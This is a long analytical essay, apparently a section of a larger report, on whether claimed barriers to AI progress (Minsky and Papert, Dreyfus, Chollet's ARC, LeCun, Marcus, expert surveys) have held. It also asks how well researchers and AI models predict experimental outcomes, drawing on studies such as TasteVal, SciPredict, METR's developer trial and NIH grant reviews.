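A perceptron is a simple learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines can't compute.

The standard small example is the task of outputting yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, and no otherwise. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the machine must output yes when either input is on alone, so a > t and b > t. It must output no when both are off, so t ≥ 0, and no when both are on, so a + b ≤ t. But the first two conditions give a + b > 2t, and 2t ≥ t because t isn't negative, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

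Minsky and Papert proved much more than this. They allowed the machine to weigh the outputs of many detectors, each of which covers part of a picture. The machine can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots only if at least one detector covers every dot. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that get larger as the picture does.

These theorems are still true, but they apply to machines with only one layer of adjustable weights. Adding a middle unit that fires when both inputs are on makes the small example easy. The machine adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the middle unit's signal, and outputs yes if the total is above one half.

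Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do this, but nobody knew whether there was a good way to train them. They stated their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Current language models have dozens of layers.

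So Minsky and Papert's hunch about extra layers was wrong, and researchers bypassed the barrier that the two had proved. Popular accounts often merge the proof with the hunch and say that the book proved neural networks useless. A forecaster in 1969 should have ruled out single-layer machines for these tasks, but the theorems gave little reason to rule out machines with more layers.

### Dreyfus on what computers can't do

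The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded on it in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. AI researchers at the time mostly tried to write down the rules of thought as operations on symbols. Dreyfus argued that people don't think this way. In his view, a good chess player sees which few moves deserve attention without checking thousands, and we understand a sentence because of practical know-how that nobody could write out in full.

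In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Two years later he lost to a chess program at MIT. People still cite this as a refutation, though he replied that he had only described the programs of 1965. The better test of his reasoning came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. This was a clear bypass, because Deep Blue won without picking out promising moves the way a person does.

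His claim about writing language rules by hand still stands, because researchers spent decades on that method and never produced a program that could converse freely on any subject. But the barrier he identified did not prevent free conversation by other methods, since language models achieve it by learning from text instead.

He also suspected that a machine couldn't share our sense of what matters without something like a human body and human needs. The fluency of current models counts against this, but his defenders can reply that the models don't understand what they write. Without a test for understanding, this claim is too vague to score.

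### Chollet and ARC

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. Chollet thought that language models did well on other tests because they had seen similar questions in training, and that this wouldn't help them with ARC because each puzzle had a new rule.

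In June 2024 François Chollet helped launch a prize of over $1 million for solving ARC. He argued that larger language models would not solve it by themselves, and the announcement read, "New ideas are needed." OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% when given the puzzles directly. Within days of the launch, Ryan Greenblatt reached about 50% on a somewhat easier public set by having the same model write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keeping those that fitted the examples.

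That December an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing power. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the model write out long chains of reasoning before it answered. Chollet accepted this as a genuine advance. ARC has since had a second version, with harder grid puzzles, and a third, which consists of small games that come without instructions.

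| Version | Early score by a language model | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | single digits at release | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% at release | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The two figures in the last row come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The lower one is the fairer comparison with other models, because it comes from the software that the foundation uses for every company's models. The higher one comes from software with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working notes. The foundation also said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

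Chollet was right that larger models of the 2024 kind would not be enough. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without long reasoning that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored only about 10% on the first version of his benchmark. He was also right that systems needed some way to adapt to a new problem while working on it. If that was the barrier he meant, OpenAI overcame it directly. If he meant that language models were the wrong starting point, his claim fared much worse, because OpenAI added this ability within six months by giving a language model more training.

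Some early failures may have had little to do with reasoning. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes an engineer's test in which models did far worse on ARC puzzles when the grids were enlarged, even though the logic stayed the same and people would hardly notice the change in size. If the models had trouble seeing the grids, the low scores of 2024 made the barrier Chollet named look bigger than it was.

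The word "scaling" is also open to dispute, because after any success the two sides can disagree about whether the change was a new idea or more of the same. A safer claim would have been that no model trained only to predict text and allowed one answer per puzzle would score above 50% by a given date.

### LeCun's table and Marcus's hallucinations

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example of something that he said no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", could learn from text. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down.

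Before the end of that year, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could answer the question correctly. Ordinary text evidently contained enough information to answer it, so the barrier was irrelevant to the exact case LeCun had named.

His wider claim, that machines need more than text to understand the physical world, lasted longer. Meta's IntPhys 2 benchmark tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott reported that the best models did only slightly better than chance, but they expected ordinary engineering to bring large improvements.

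AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made a similar claim in its chapter on robots and other embodied systems. The chapter argued that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share, and that this knowledge "can only come from interaction". It did not name a question that a model trained on text would get wrong, so its claim is harder to check than LeCun's.

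Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, published a list of predictions about GPT-4 in December 2022, about three months before its release. One was that the model would still often make things up, fluently and without warning. OpenAI acknowledged at the release that it did. Khoja and Hiscott found that GPT-5 still made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, though Anthropic's models did so far less often.

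Marcus correctly forecast that the next model would make things up, but he took little risk. Earlier models had done so, and anyone could have made the same forecast without a theory of why. His larger claim is that language models will never be reliable without a different kind of component. To make that testable, he would have to say how low the error rate must go before he would abandon the claim.

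### Why famous failures don't give a failure rate

Failed claims of this kind are much easier to remember than ones that have held up. When someone does what was said to be impossible, it makes news and somebody looks up the old quotation, but there is nothing to report while nobody has done it. This weakens the argument, common among people who expect rapid progress, that the next sceptic is probably wrong because Dreyfus, LeCun and the scientists who doubted powered flight all were.

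Suppose that a fraction f of all barrier claims fail within twenty years, that people remember a failed claim with probability a, and that they remember one that held with probability b. Then

share of failures among remembered claims = f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

If people remember half of the claims that failed but only 2% of the claims that held, a true failure rate of 10% gives a collection in which 74% of the claims failed. A true rate of 50% gives 96%. The true rate is five times higher in the second case, but most of the remembered claims failed in both. Nobody knows what share of each kind of claim people actually remember, so we can't work out the true failure rate from the collection.

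Sceptics have their own collection of failed predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took almost forty. A list of such predictions makes every barrier look solid, for the same reason.

An estimate of how often barrier claims fail should also include those that have not yet failed, without counting them as permanently true. AI Impacts' study of conjectures counted each open problem as having lasted so far, and the same method would work here. Suppose someone records 60 barrier claims as people make them, and ten years later 15 have failed. The ten-year failure rate is then 25%, and the other 45 claims may still fail later.

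The famous cases show how claims about decisive barriers can go wrong. Dreyfus, and Minsky and Papert, were right about a particular method but wrong when they extended the claim to other methods or to the goal itself. That is a reason to ask any claimant which methods the barrier applies to, but these cases can't be used to estimate how likely the answer is to be right.

### Brooks's scorecard

A complete record of predictions avoids relying on memory. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018. He has reviewed it every New Year's Day since, and plans to continue until 2050. Many entries have the form "no earlier than" a given year, and some also have a "by" date.

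For example, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027. He later credited himself with a correct prediction, counting ChatGPT and similar models as the next big thing, though someone else might object that these models are deep learning. He also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo has offered the public something very like this in San Francisco since 2024. Brooks stresses that staff can help the cars remotely, so whether his prediction was wrong depends on what "driverless" means.

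Brooks can't quietly drop entries from his scorecard, so it is an unusually honest record. But a "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right, because it fails only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside everything would have a perfect record until one of the events happened, which could take decades. Entries that also give a latest date are a much stronger test. Brooks gave no probabilities for most of his predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

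### The AAAI survey

Researchers have published several lists of what AI lacks before anyone knows the outcome. Checking every item could eventually give a fair failure rate for such claims.

Twenty-four experienced researchers, including Brooks, wrote AAAI's March 2025 report, which included a survey of 475 people. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the survey's most quoted result, that 76% of respondents said scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

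About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, while about a fifth of the whole sample were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, and just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. The 76% may therefore be a share of a smaller group that was particularly interested in AGI.

A larger problem is that the 76%'s claim is too vague to score, because the survey doesn't specify what would prove it wrong. Suppose a company builds AGI from a language model with a new kind of memory. The majority could say that scaling wasn't enough, and the minority could say that the company had scaled up an existing approach and added a part.

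The same is true of the finding that 61.8% of those who answered thought human-level reasoning would need at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit facts and rules. A quarter said at least three-quarters. But a neural network can write a program and run it, and nobody has said how to measure what percentage of such a system is symbolic. Counting lines of code, computing time or the number of answers that depended on the program would give three different figures.

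The report is more specific about current shortcomings. The Decoder lists long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. Someone could build a test for each of these.

### The AI Security Institute's interviews

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what prevents current systems from automating most cognitive work and published a summary in October 2025. Unlike the AAAI respondents, most of these experts believed that scaling up language models would be enough. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes six limitations and what would indicate progress on each.

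| Limitation | Situation at the time | Signs of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to check | Expert level in parts of mathematics and coding, weaker where nobody can quickly check the answer | A win in a contest with human judges, such as an essay prize |
| Tasks that take people a long time | People were ahead on tasks of more than a few hours | Longer METR time horizons, including outside software |
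| Messy environments | A Claude model ran a vending machine and made no profit | Better results in similar field tests |
| Reliability | Confident errors, which add up over long tasks | Better scores on hallucination and long-reasoning benchmarks |
| Adaptability | No obvious way for models to learn on the job by themselves | Practical use of methods that let a model update its own weights |
| Original insight | AI-written papers mostly recycled old ideas | Papers in top journals, and more AI hypotheses that turn out to be true |

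The two groups of experts disagreed about whether scaling would be enough, but they named several of the same gaps, including learning on the job and staying on course through a long task. That agreement deserves more weight than either group's opinion about AGI, because it is harder to attribute to which side the experts were on.

AISI's signs are much easier to observe than anything in the AAAI survey. Within months of the interviews, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours at 50% success, well beyond "a few hours", though with a wide margin of error. A paper in a top journal has proved harder to judge, as *Hurtling through 2026* reports.

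But these are signs of progress, and AISI didn't say what level of performance would mean a limitation was gone. One essay prize could be luck. The level matters for reliability, for example. Systems that get 99% and 99.9% of steps right would both look very reliable on a benchmark of single questions. But if they can't correct their mistakes, the gap between them grows very large over a hundred steps, as in Harms's example of a hundred separate years.

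### A ten-part definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a more exact approach. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and adapts tests that psychologists give to people. The theory comes from a century of statistical work on which human abilities tend to go together, so it may not be the best way to divide up a machine's abilities.

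| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Marcus is a co-author. The retrieval row includes hallucination and shows no gain between the two models, so it fits his prediction fairly well.

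A total score can hide a fatal gap, since a system that could never form a new memory could still score 90. Khoja, another co-author, acknowledged in his essay with Hiscott that the whole system may be only as strong as its weakest part. They also warned that a model can imitate long-term memory by keeping a lot of text in its context window, which becomes impractical over weeks or months.

The essay then sorts the gaps by whether closing them needs ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a change as large as the transformer. Khoja and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering would probably close every gap except the storage of long-term memories, which needed a standard breakthrough. They based this partly on the speed of recent gains. On a subset of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% fifteen months later,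 and people scored 88.9%.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He gave no separate number for the memory barrier, but these forecasts imply a minimum. A model with full marks on the other nine abilities has 90 points, so it still needs more than 5 of the 10 points for storing memories. He must therefore give at least a 50% chance that a model gets more than halfway on that item by the end of 2028. If models reach 90 and stay there because they can't store memories, we will know that he misjudged the memory barrier.

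However, other people may not accept the score as a verdict on AGI. Seven months later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) said there was still no clear framework for measuring progress, and proposed a new one from Google DeepMind.

### What LEAP's experts expect to remain a problem

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, LEAP, is the only one of these sources that fixes a date for judging its forecasts. In the first survey, panellists suggested what current AI systems lacked, and the organisers grouped the answers into seven limitations. In the second, in August and September 2025, panellists forecast what percentage of the panel's experts would still call each limitation serious at the end of 2030. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the forecasts of 277 experts.

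| Limitation | Median forecast of experts who will call it serious | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Robotics and the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalizing to unfamiliar tasks | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

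The experts were least worried about long-term memory, the one ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in the ten-part definition. The two lists are closer than this suggests, because Hendrycks and colleagues included continual learning under memory storage, while LEAP put it with self-monitoring, at the top of the table. Many of LEAP's forecasters called that the core unsolved problem. One wrote, "I don't know how to solve this with RL [reinforcement learning]". Those who expected most limitations to fade thought more computing power, larger models and more data would be enough.

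Murphy, Rosenberg, Canedy and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that a vote will settle the question. In January 2031, the organisers will ask the panel, or a similar one, whether each limitation "remains serious", meaning that it still constrains the economic value or real-world impact of the best systems. This standard is easy to meet, since even a rare fault can cost a hospital or a law firm a great deal. Policy researchers and economists make up about 55% of the panel, and one forecaster expected them to be especially likely to rate failures on unfamiliar tasks as serious.

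The answers are shares of a vote, not probabilities, as with LEAP's question about slow and rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that many respondents probably misread that earlier question, which was long and complicated. If some of them misread this one in the same way, the table mixes vote shares with probabilities.

The same survey asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems each with a $1 million prize. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those with low forecasts thought that the problems needed deep new concepts, which current kinds of AI could not produce, and several said that AI would need entirely new architectures.

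Some of them supported this with low scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard research-level problems. Models then solved fewer than 10% of them. A year later, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, so the benchmark no longer supported the claim. The barrier may still exist, because solving a problem that a mathematician has already solved to write a test isn't the same as solving one that nobody has been able to solve. OpenAI has since made a claim about one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, so a forecaster who waits for the prize could not see it awarded in 2027 even if the proof is correct.

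LEAP's question about limitations has a fixed date, but the answers may not show which barrier was overcome. The item at the top of the table combines noticing one's own mistakes, knowing when to ask for help, and learning new skills after training. If models can learn new skills after training by 2030 but can't do the other two, a panellist will still have to choose between "agree" and "disagree".

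## Can researchers predict which experiments and projects will succeed?

Laboratory heads and funders mostly choose among particular experiments and projects. There are a great many of these, and they give results within months or a few years. Researchers' judgement should therefore be easier to test on them than on predictions of when a whole field will reach a milestone, which may be decades away.

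Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested 25 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. The researchers read descriptions of two ideas, such as two ways of getting a language model to break its own rules, and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. For each of five topics, five researchers judged the same 6 to 12 pairs. They had written an average of 18.6 papers, and 68% of them had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair.

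| Forecaster | Pairs right, out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher in each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

Wen and colleagues built the AI system by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and connecting it to a search engine for papers. They concluded that it beat human experts by a large margin.

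Forty-five pairs are too few to show that. A coin tossed 45 times gives between 16 and 29 heads about 96% of the time, and the system's 29 is at the top of that range. The researchers' 22 is what we would expect from guessing, but it is also compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 63%. If the system and the majority vote were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, one would still beat the other by seven pairs or more about one time in six.

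The better evidence for the system comes from the full test set of 1,585 pairs, where it was right 77% of the time, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. But researchers judged only the 45 pairs, which Wen and colleagues describe as a challenging subset. The system did worse on those 45 than on the full set, so the researchers might also have done better on an ordinary sample.

The 60% for the best researchers is even weaker evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best person in each topic using the same pairs they used to calculate that figure. If five people each guessed nine pairs by tossing a coin, the luckiest would get 6.2 right on average, or 69%. To show that the best researchers were more skilled, someone would have to choose them on one set of pairs and test them on another.

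The researchers also agreed with each other less than the 75.1% rate at which they sided with the majority suggests, because each researcher's own vote helped determine that majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The researchers may therefore have had very little information to combine by voting.

### What published papers leave out

All the pairs came from AI conference papers. Both ideas in a pair had to come from the same paper, because two papers may use different data or settings. Wen and colleagues also dropped ties and pairs with results on fewer than three benchmarks. These rules make the comparisons fair, but they may have made the test too easy or too hard.

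The test could be too easy, because authors rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so anyone who can tell which idea is the paper's own has a good clue to the winner. Wen and colleagues removed results and dates from the descriptions, and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. The researchers evidently got little help from such clues, and they often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one.

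The test could be too hard because it leaves out most bad ideas. A researcher may reject several ideas in an afternoon and never write a paper about them. When an idea appears in a results table, even as the older method for comparison, its authors and some reviewers have usually already judged it to be good. So someone could do no better than chance on these pairs and still be very good at rejecting hopeless ideas, which is a large part of the job. The same problem affects research grants, where we can also calculate its effect.

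### Knowing which results one can predict

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test in the natural sciences. Its 405 questions come from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and what the scientists measured, and asks for the result. About 40% are multiple-choice, 32% ask for a short explanation, and 28% ask for a number that must fall within a range set by specialists. The experts who took the test each answered questions close to their own specialty, and three-quarters of them had doctorates.

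They got 82 of the 405 right, or 20%. They did best in physics, with 26%, and worst in chemistry, with 9%. With a summary of relevant earlier findings, they got only three more right. The AI models scored between 14% and 26%.

These figures look much worse than the NLP researchers' 49%, but guessing also works much less often here. Someone who guesses a number will rarely hit the right range. The multiple-choice questions have three or four options each, so guessing on all of them would give about 10% to 13% of the total.

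The experts also rated how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very feasible). They were right on about 5% of the questions they rated 1 and about 80% of those they rated 5. The AI models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how predictable they rated the result.

The experts could predict few results, but they had a good idea of which ones they could predict. If they were right on 80% of the questions they gave the top rating of 5, on at least 5% of the rest and on 20% overall, then they gave that rating to at most about a fifth of the questions.

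Knowing which of your predictions are likely to be right is a separate skill from getting more of them right. Suppose two chemists, Ann and Ben, each predict the results of 100 experiments, and each gets 20 right. Ann can't tell which of her predictions are more likely to be right, so she gives each a 20% chance. Ben gives 80% to 20 of his predictions and 5% to the other 80, and he is right on 16 of the first group and 4 of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's Brier score is better, at 0.07 compared with Ann's 0.16.

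Their laboratory could skip the 20 experiments that Ben is confident about and accept four wrong conclusions. If it skipped 20 experiments based on Ann's answers, it should expect 16. Ann can't help the laboratory decide what to run, even though she knows as many answers as Ben does. A researcher who says "I don't know" to most questions about her field may therefore be a better adviser than one who always gives an answer.

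Sehwag and colleagues found that the AI models also did better on questions that the human experts had rated more predictable. So the ratings reflect something about the questions themselves, not only how sure each expert felt. Question format may explain part of this, since the models did best on multiple-choice questions and the experts may have rated those more predictable.

Experts' confidence isn't a reliable guide to their accuracy in every field. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports 384 ratings by experts, who also gave their confidence on a five-point scale. Their confidence averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and being right was 0.056, which could easily be chance, and familiarity with the subject didn't help either. Perhaps natural scientists can recognise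 results that follow from well-established principles, and social science has fewer such principles. A funder should check whether confidence is related to accuracy in an expert's field before relying on that expert's confidence.

### Measuring research taste

Besides predicting single results, a researcher deciding how to spend a research budget has to choose the next experiment in light of the last one and judge whether a small improvement is real. Many researchers call this skill research taste, which also includes choosing the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) chose the problems themselves and measured only the part of taste that concerns experiments.

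They designed eight machine-learning tasks, which they keep secret. They published a separate example task, which is to choose training data for a small language model from a large pile of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The person or AI model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and may not write any code. A separate AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Every Researcher uses the same coding model, so differences in programming skill should have little effect on the outcome.

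Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an AI chip, and last up to 120 hours in all. After an experiment, the Researcher sees how well the result does on one dataset. The final score comes from another dataset that the Researcher never sees, so it doesn't reward tuning the solution to the visible data.

Jaffe and Sherburn defined taste by how much computing time someone needs to reach a given score. Suppose an expert uses all 40 hours to reach her final score, and an AI model reaches the same score after 20. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, they compare the time each took to reach the model's score. If the expert reached it in 10 hours and the model needed 40, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. They averaged the multipliers across tasks with a geometric mean, so 4 on one task and 0.25 on another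 average to 1. For models far above or below the experts, they used other AI models as intermediate points of comparison.

The human baseline came from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject first. The experts worked under the same limits as the AI models and had no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

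Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 AI models in the main test, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including pay. The leading models' multipliers had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

But Opus 5.5's final scores, measured from a simple starting solution, were only 14% better than the experts'. On this measure, the models' scores had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. Both findings make sense if most of the progress in an attempt comes early. When the expert's score hardly rises in the last 20 hours, a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. So a small difference in the quality of the result can produce a multiplier of 2.3.

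The baseline is the best human attempt, so it is harder to beat than a typical expert. But the experts may have been at a disadvantage because they weren't used to describing every experiment to an AI coder. An automatic check rejected about 5.6 of their descriptions per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. These rejections used no computing time, and the experts had far fewer of them by the end. Each expert made only one attempt, so we can't tell which experts had good taste and which were lucky (a later section discusses how many predictions that would take).

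The tasks are also tidier than most research. The Researcher gets a quick, reliable score after every attempt, which people working on a new problem often don't have. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks without this feedback, and the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts in the comparison had received the scores, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Still, much of what the benchmark measures may be skill at raising a score the Researcher can check.

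They also labelled 540 of the AI models' final solutions for originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of the experts' solutions combined existing methods, 20% only tuned one, and 8% changed a component. A task that lasts 40 computing hours may not reward invention, so this is weak evidence about whether AI models or human experts would do better on a problem that needs a new idea.

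The strongest experts were better at judging whether a result was significant. They began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best AI models, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

This variation also limits how well anyone can predict results. In a separate test without human forecasters, Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to predict the scores of experiments from the main study. To estimate the unavoidable error, they reran 24 experiments nine times each. Even someone who knew every experiment's true average score would have about a third as much error as someone who repeated the previous score. So we shouldn't expect even a perfect judge to be right every time, in this test or on the NLP researchers' pairs.

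*IdeaTaste* (2026) defines taste differently, as how well AI models predict what a research community will choose to work on. As the paper acknowledges, this isn't the same as predicting what will succeed, since a field can spend years on a fashionable method that leads nowhere. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also compared AI proposals and human papers that fell outside the community's later choices, and judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. So the AI models' unusual ideas probably weren't simply good ideas that the field had overlooked.

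### Forecasts of experiments on people

Economists have tested forecasters on a larger scale. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Different groups had different reasons to press quickly, such as a payment per hundred points, a donation to charity, or hearing how well others had done. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academic experts the results for three groups and asked them to forecast the other 15.

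The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging helped a lot here, unlike with the votes on NLP ideas.

It was much harder to tell in advance which individuals to trust. Professors did no better than more junior researchers. People with more citations, people in the most relevant field, and people who had used this kind of online experiment before also did no better than those without these advantages. The forecasters had expected these things to matter.

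The experts had smaller errors than undergraduates, business students and online workers, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. DellaVigna and Pope then selected a group of non-experts, partly by how well they had forecast the results of some treatments. This group beat the experts on the other treatments, so a small amount of evidence about someone's forecasts predicted accuracy better than academic credentials did.

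These forecasts were easier than some because the treatments differed widely. Most people would guess that good pay makes people press faster than no pay. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder case. Thirty scientists designed 54 programmes to get about 61,000 members of a gym chain to exercise more, and independent judges failed to predict which would work best. Specialists had designed every programme hoping it would work, so there were probably few obviously bad ones to pick out. The NLP ideas posed a similar problem.

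Forecasters have done better at predicting whether published findings will hold up. In a prediction market on replications, researchers trade shares that pay, for example, $1 if a repeat of the study finds the original effect, so a price of 70 cents implies about a 70% chance that it will. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half of the findings replicated, and the markets predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of the 103, which is well above chance for that many cases.

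The traders had an advantage over someone forecasting a new experiment, because they could see the original result. Findings with weaker statistical evidence replicated less often, so even a simple rule based on the original paper would have helped predict which ones replicated. The market may not have added much, since the traders' average answers to a survey predicted the outcomes almost as well as the market prices did (a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.58).

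METR's trial of AI tools for software developers shows that experts can all be wrong in the same direction (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

| Source | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
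|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' own forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the measured result was 2% to 39% more time. The developers' forecasts came closest, perhaps because they knew their own projects, but they expected to save time and still believed they had after finishing the work.

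Everyone was forecasting the same number from one experiment with 16 developers, so it would be unfair to count their errors as dozens of separate mistakes. The result also applied only to the tools of early 2025. In 2026 METR wrote that newer tools probably made developers faster, though it could no longer measure this well, partly because many developers didn't want to work without them.

### Do review scores predict what a grant produces?

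Funding agencies regularly forecast which projects will succeed. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score applications. The agency converts many of these scores to percentiles, where a lower number is better, and mostly funds the applications below a cut-off. If the panels can tell which projects will succeed, grants with better scores should produce more.

*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) tested whether review panels' scores predicted the results of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer related patents. These differences remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. The panels had apparently noticed something in the proposals that the applicants'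 reputations didn't reveal.

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reached a much less favourable conclusion in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (2016). They used the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because agencies had become much more selective. They found that the scores of these grants were poor at separating the productive projects from the others.

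Both papers can be right. One reason is a statistical effect called range restriction, which weakens a correlation when we look only at cases that have already passed a selection. Height matters a great deal in basketball, for example, but much less among professional players, who are nearly all tall. If r is the correlation between score and later success among all applications, the correlation among the funded ones is roughly

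r(funded) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where u is the spread of the scores among funded applications divided by their spread among all applications. Suppose the panels' judgements follow a bell curve and the agency funds the best fifth. Then u is about 0.47. If r is 0.5, the correlation among funded grants is only 0.26.

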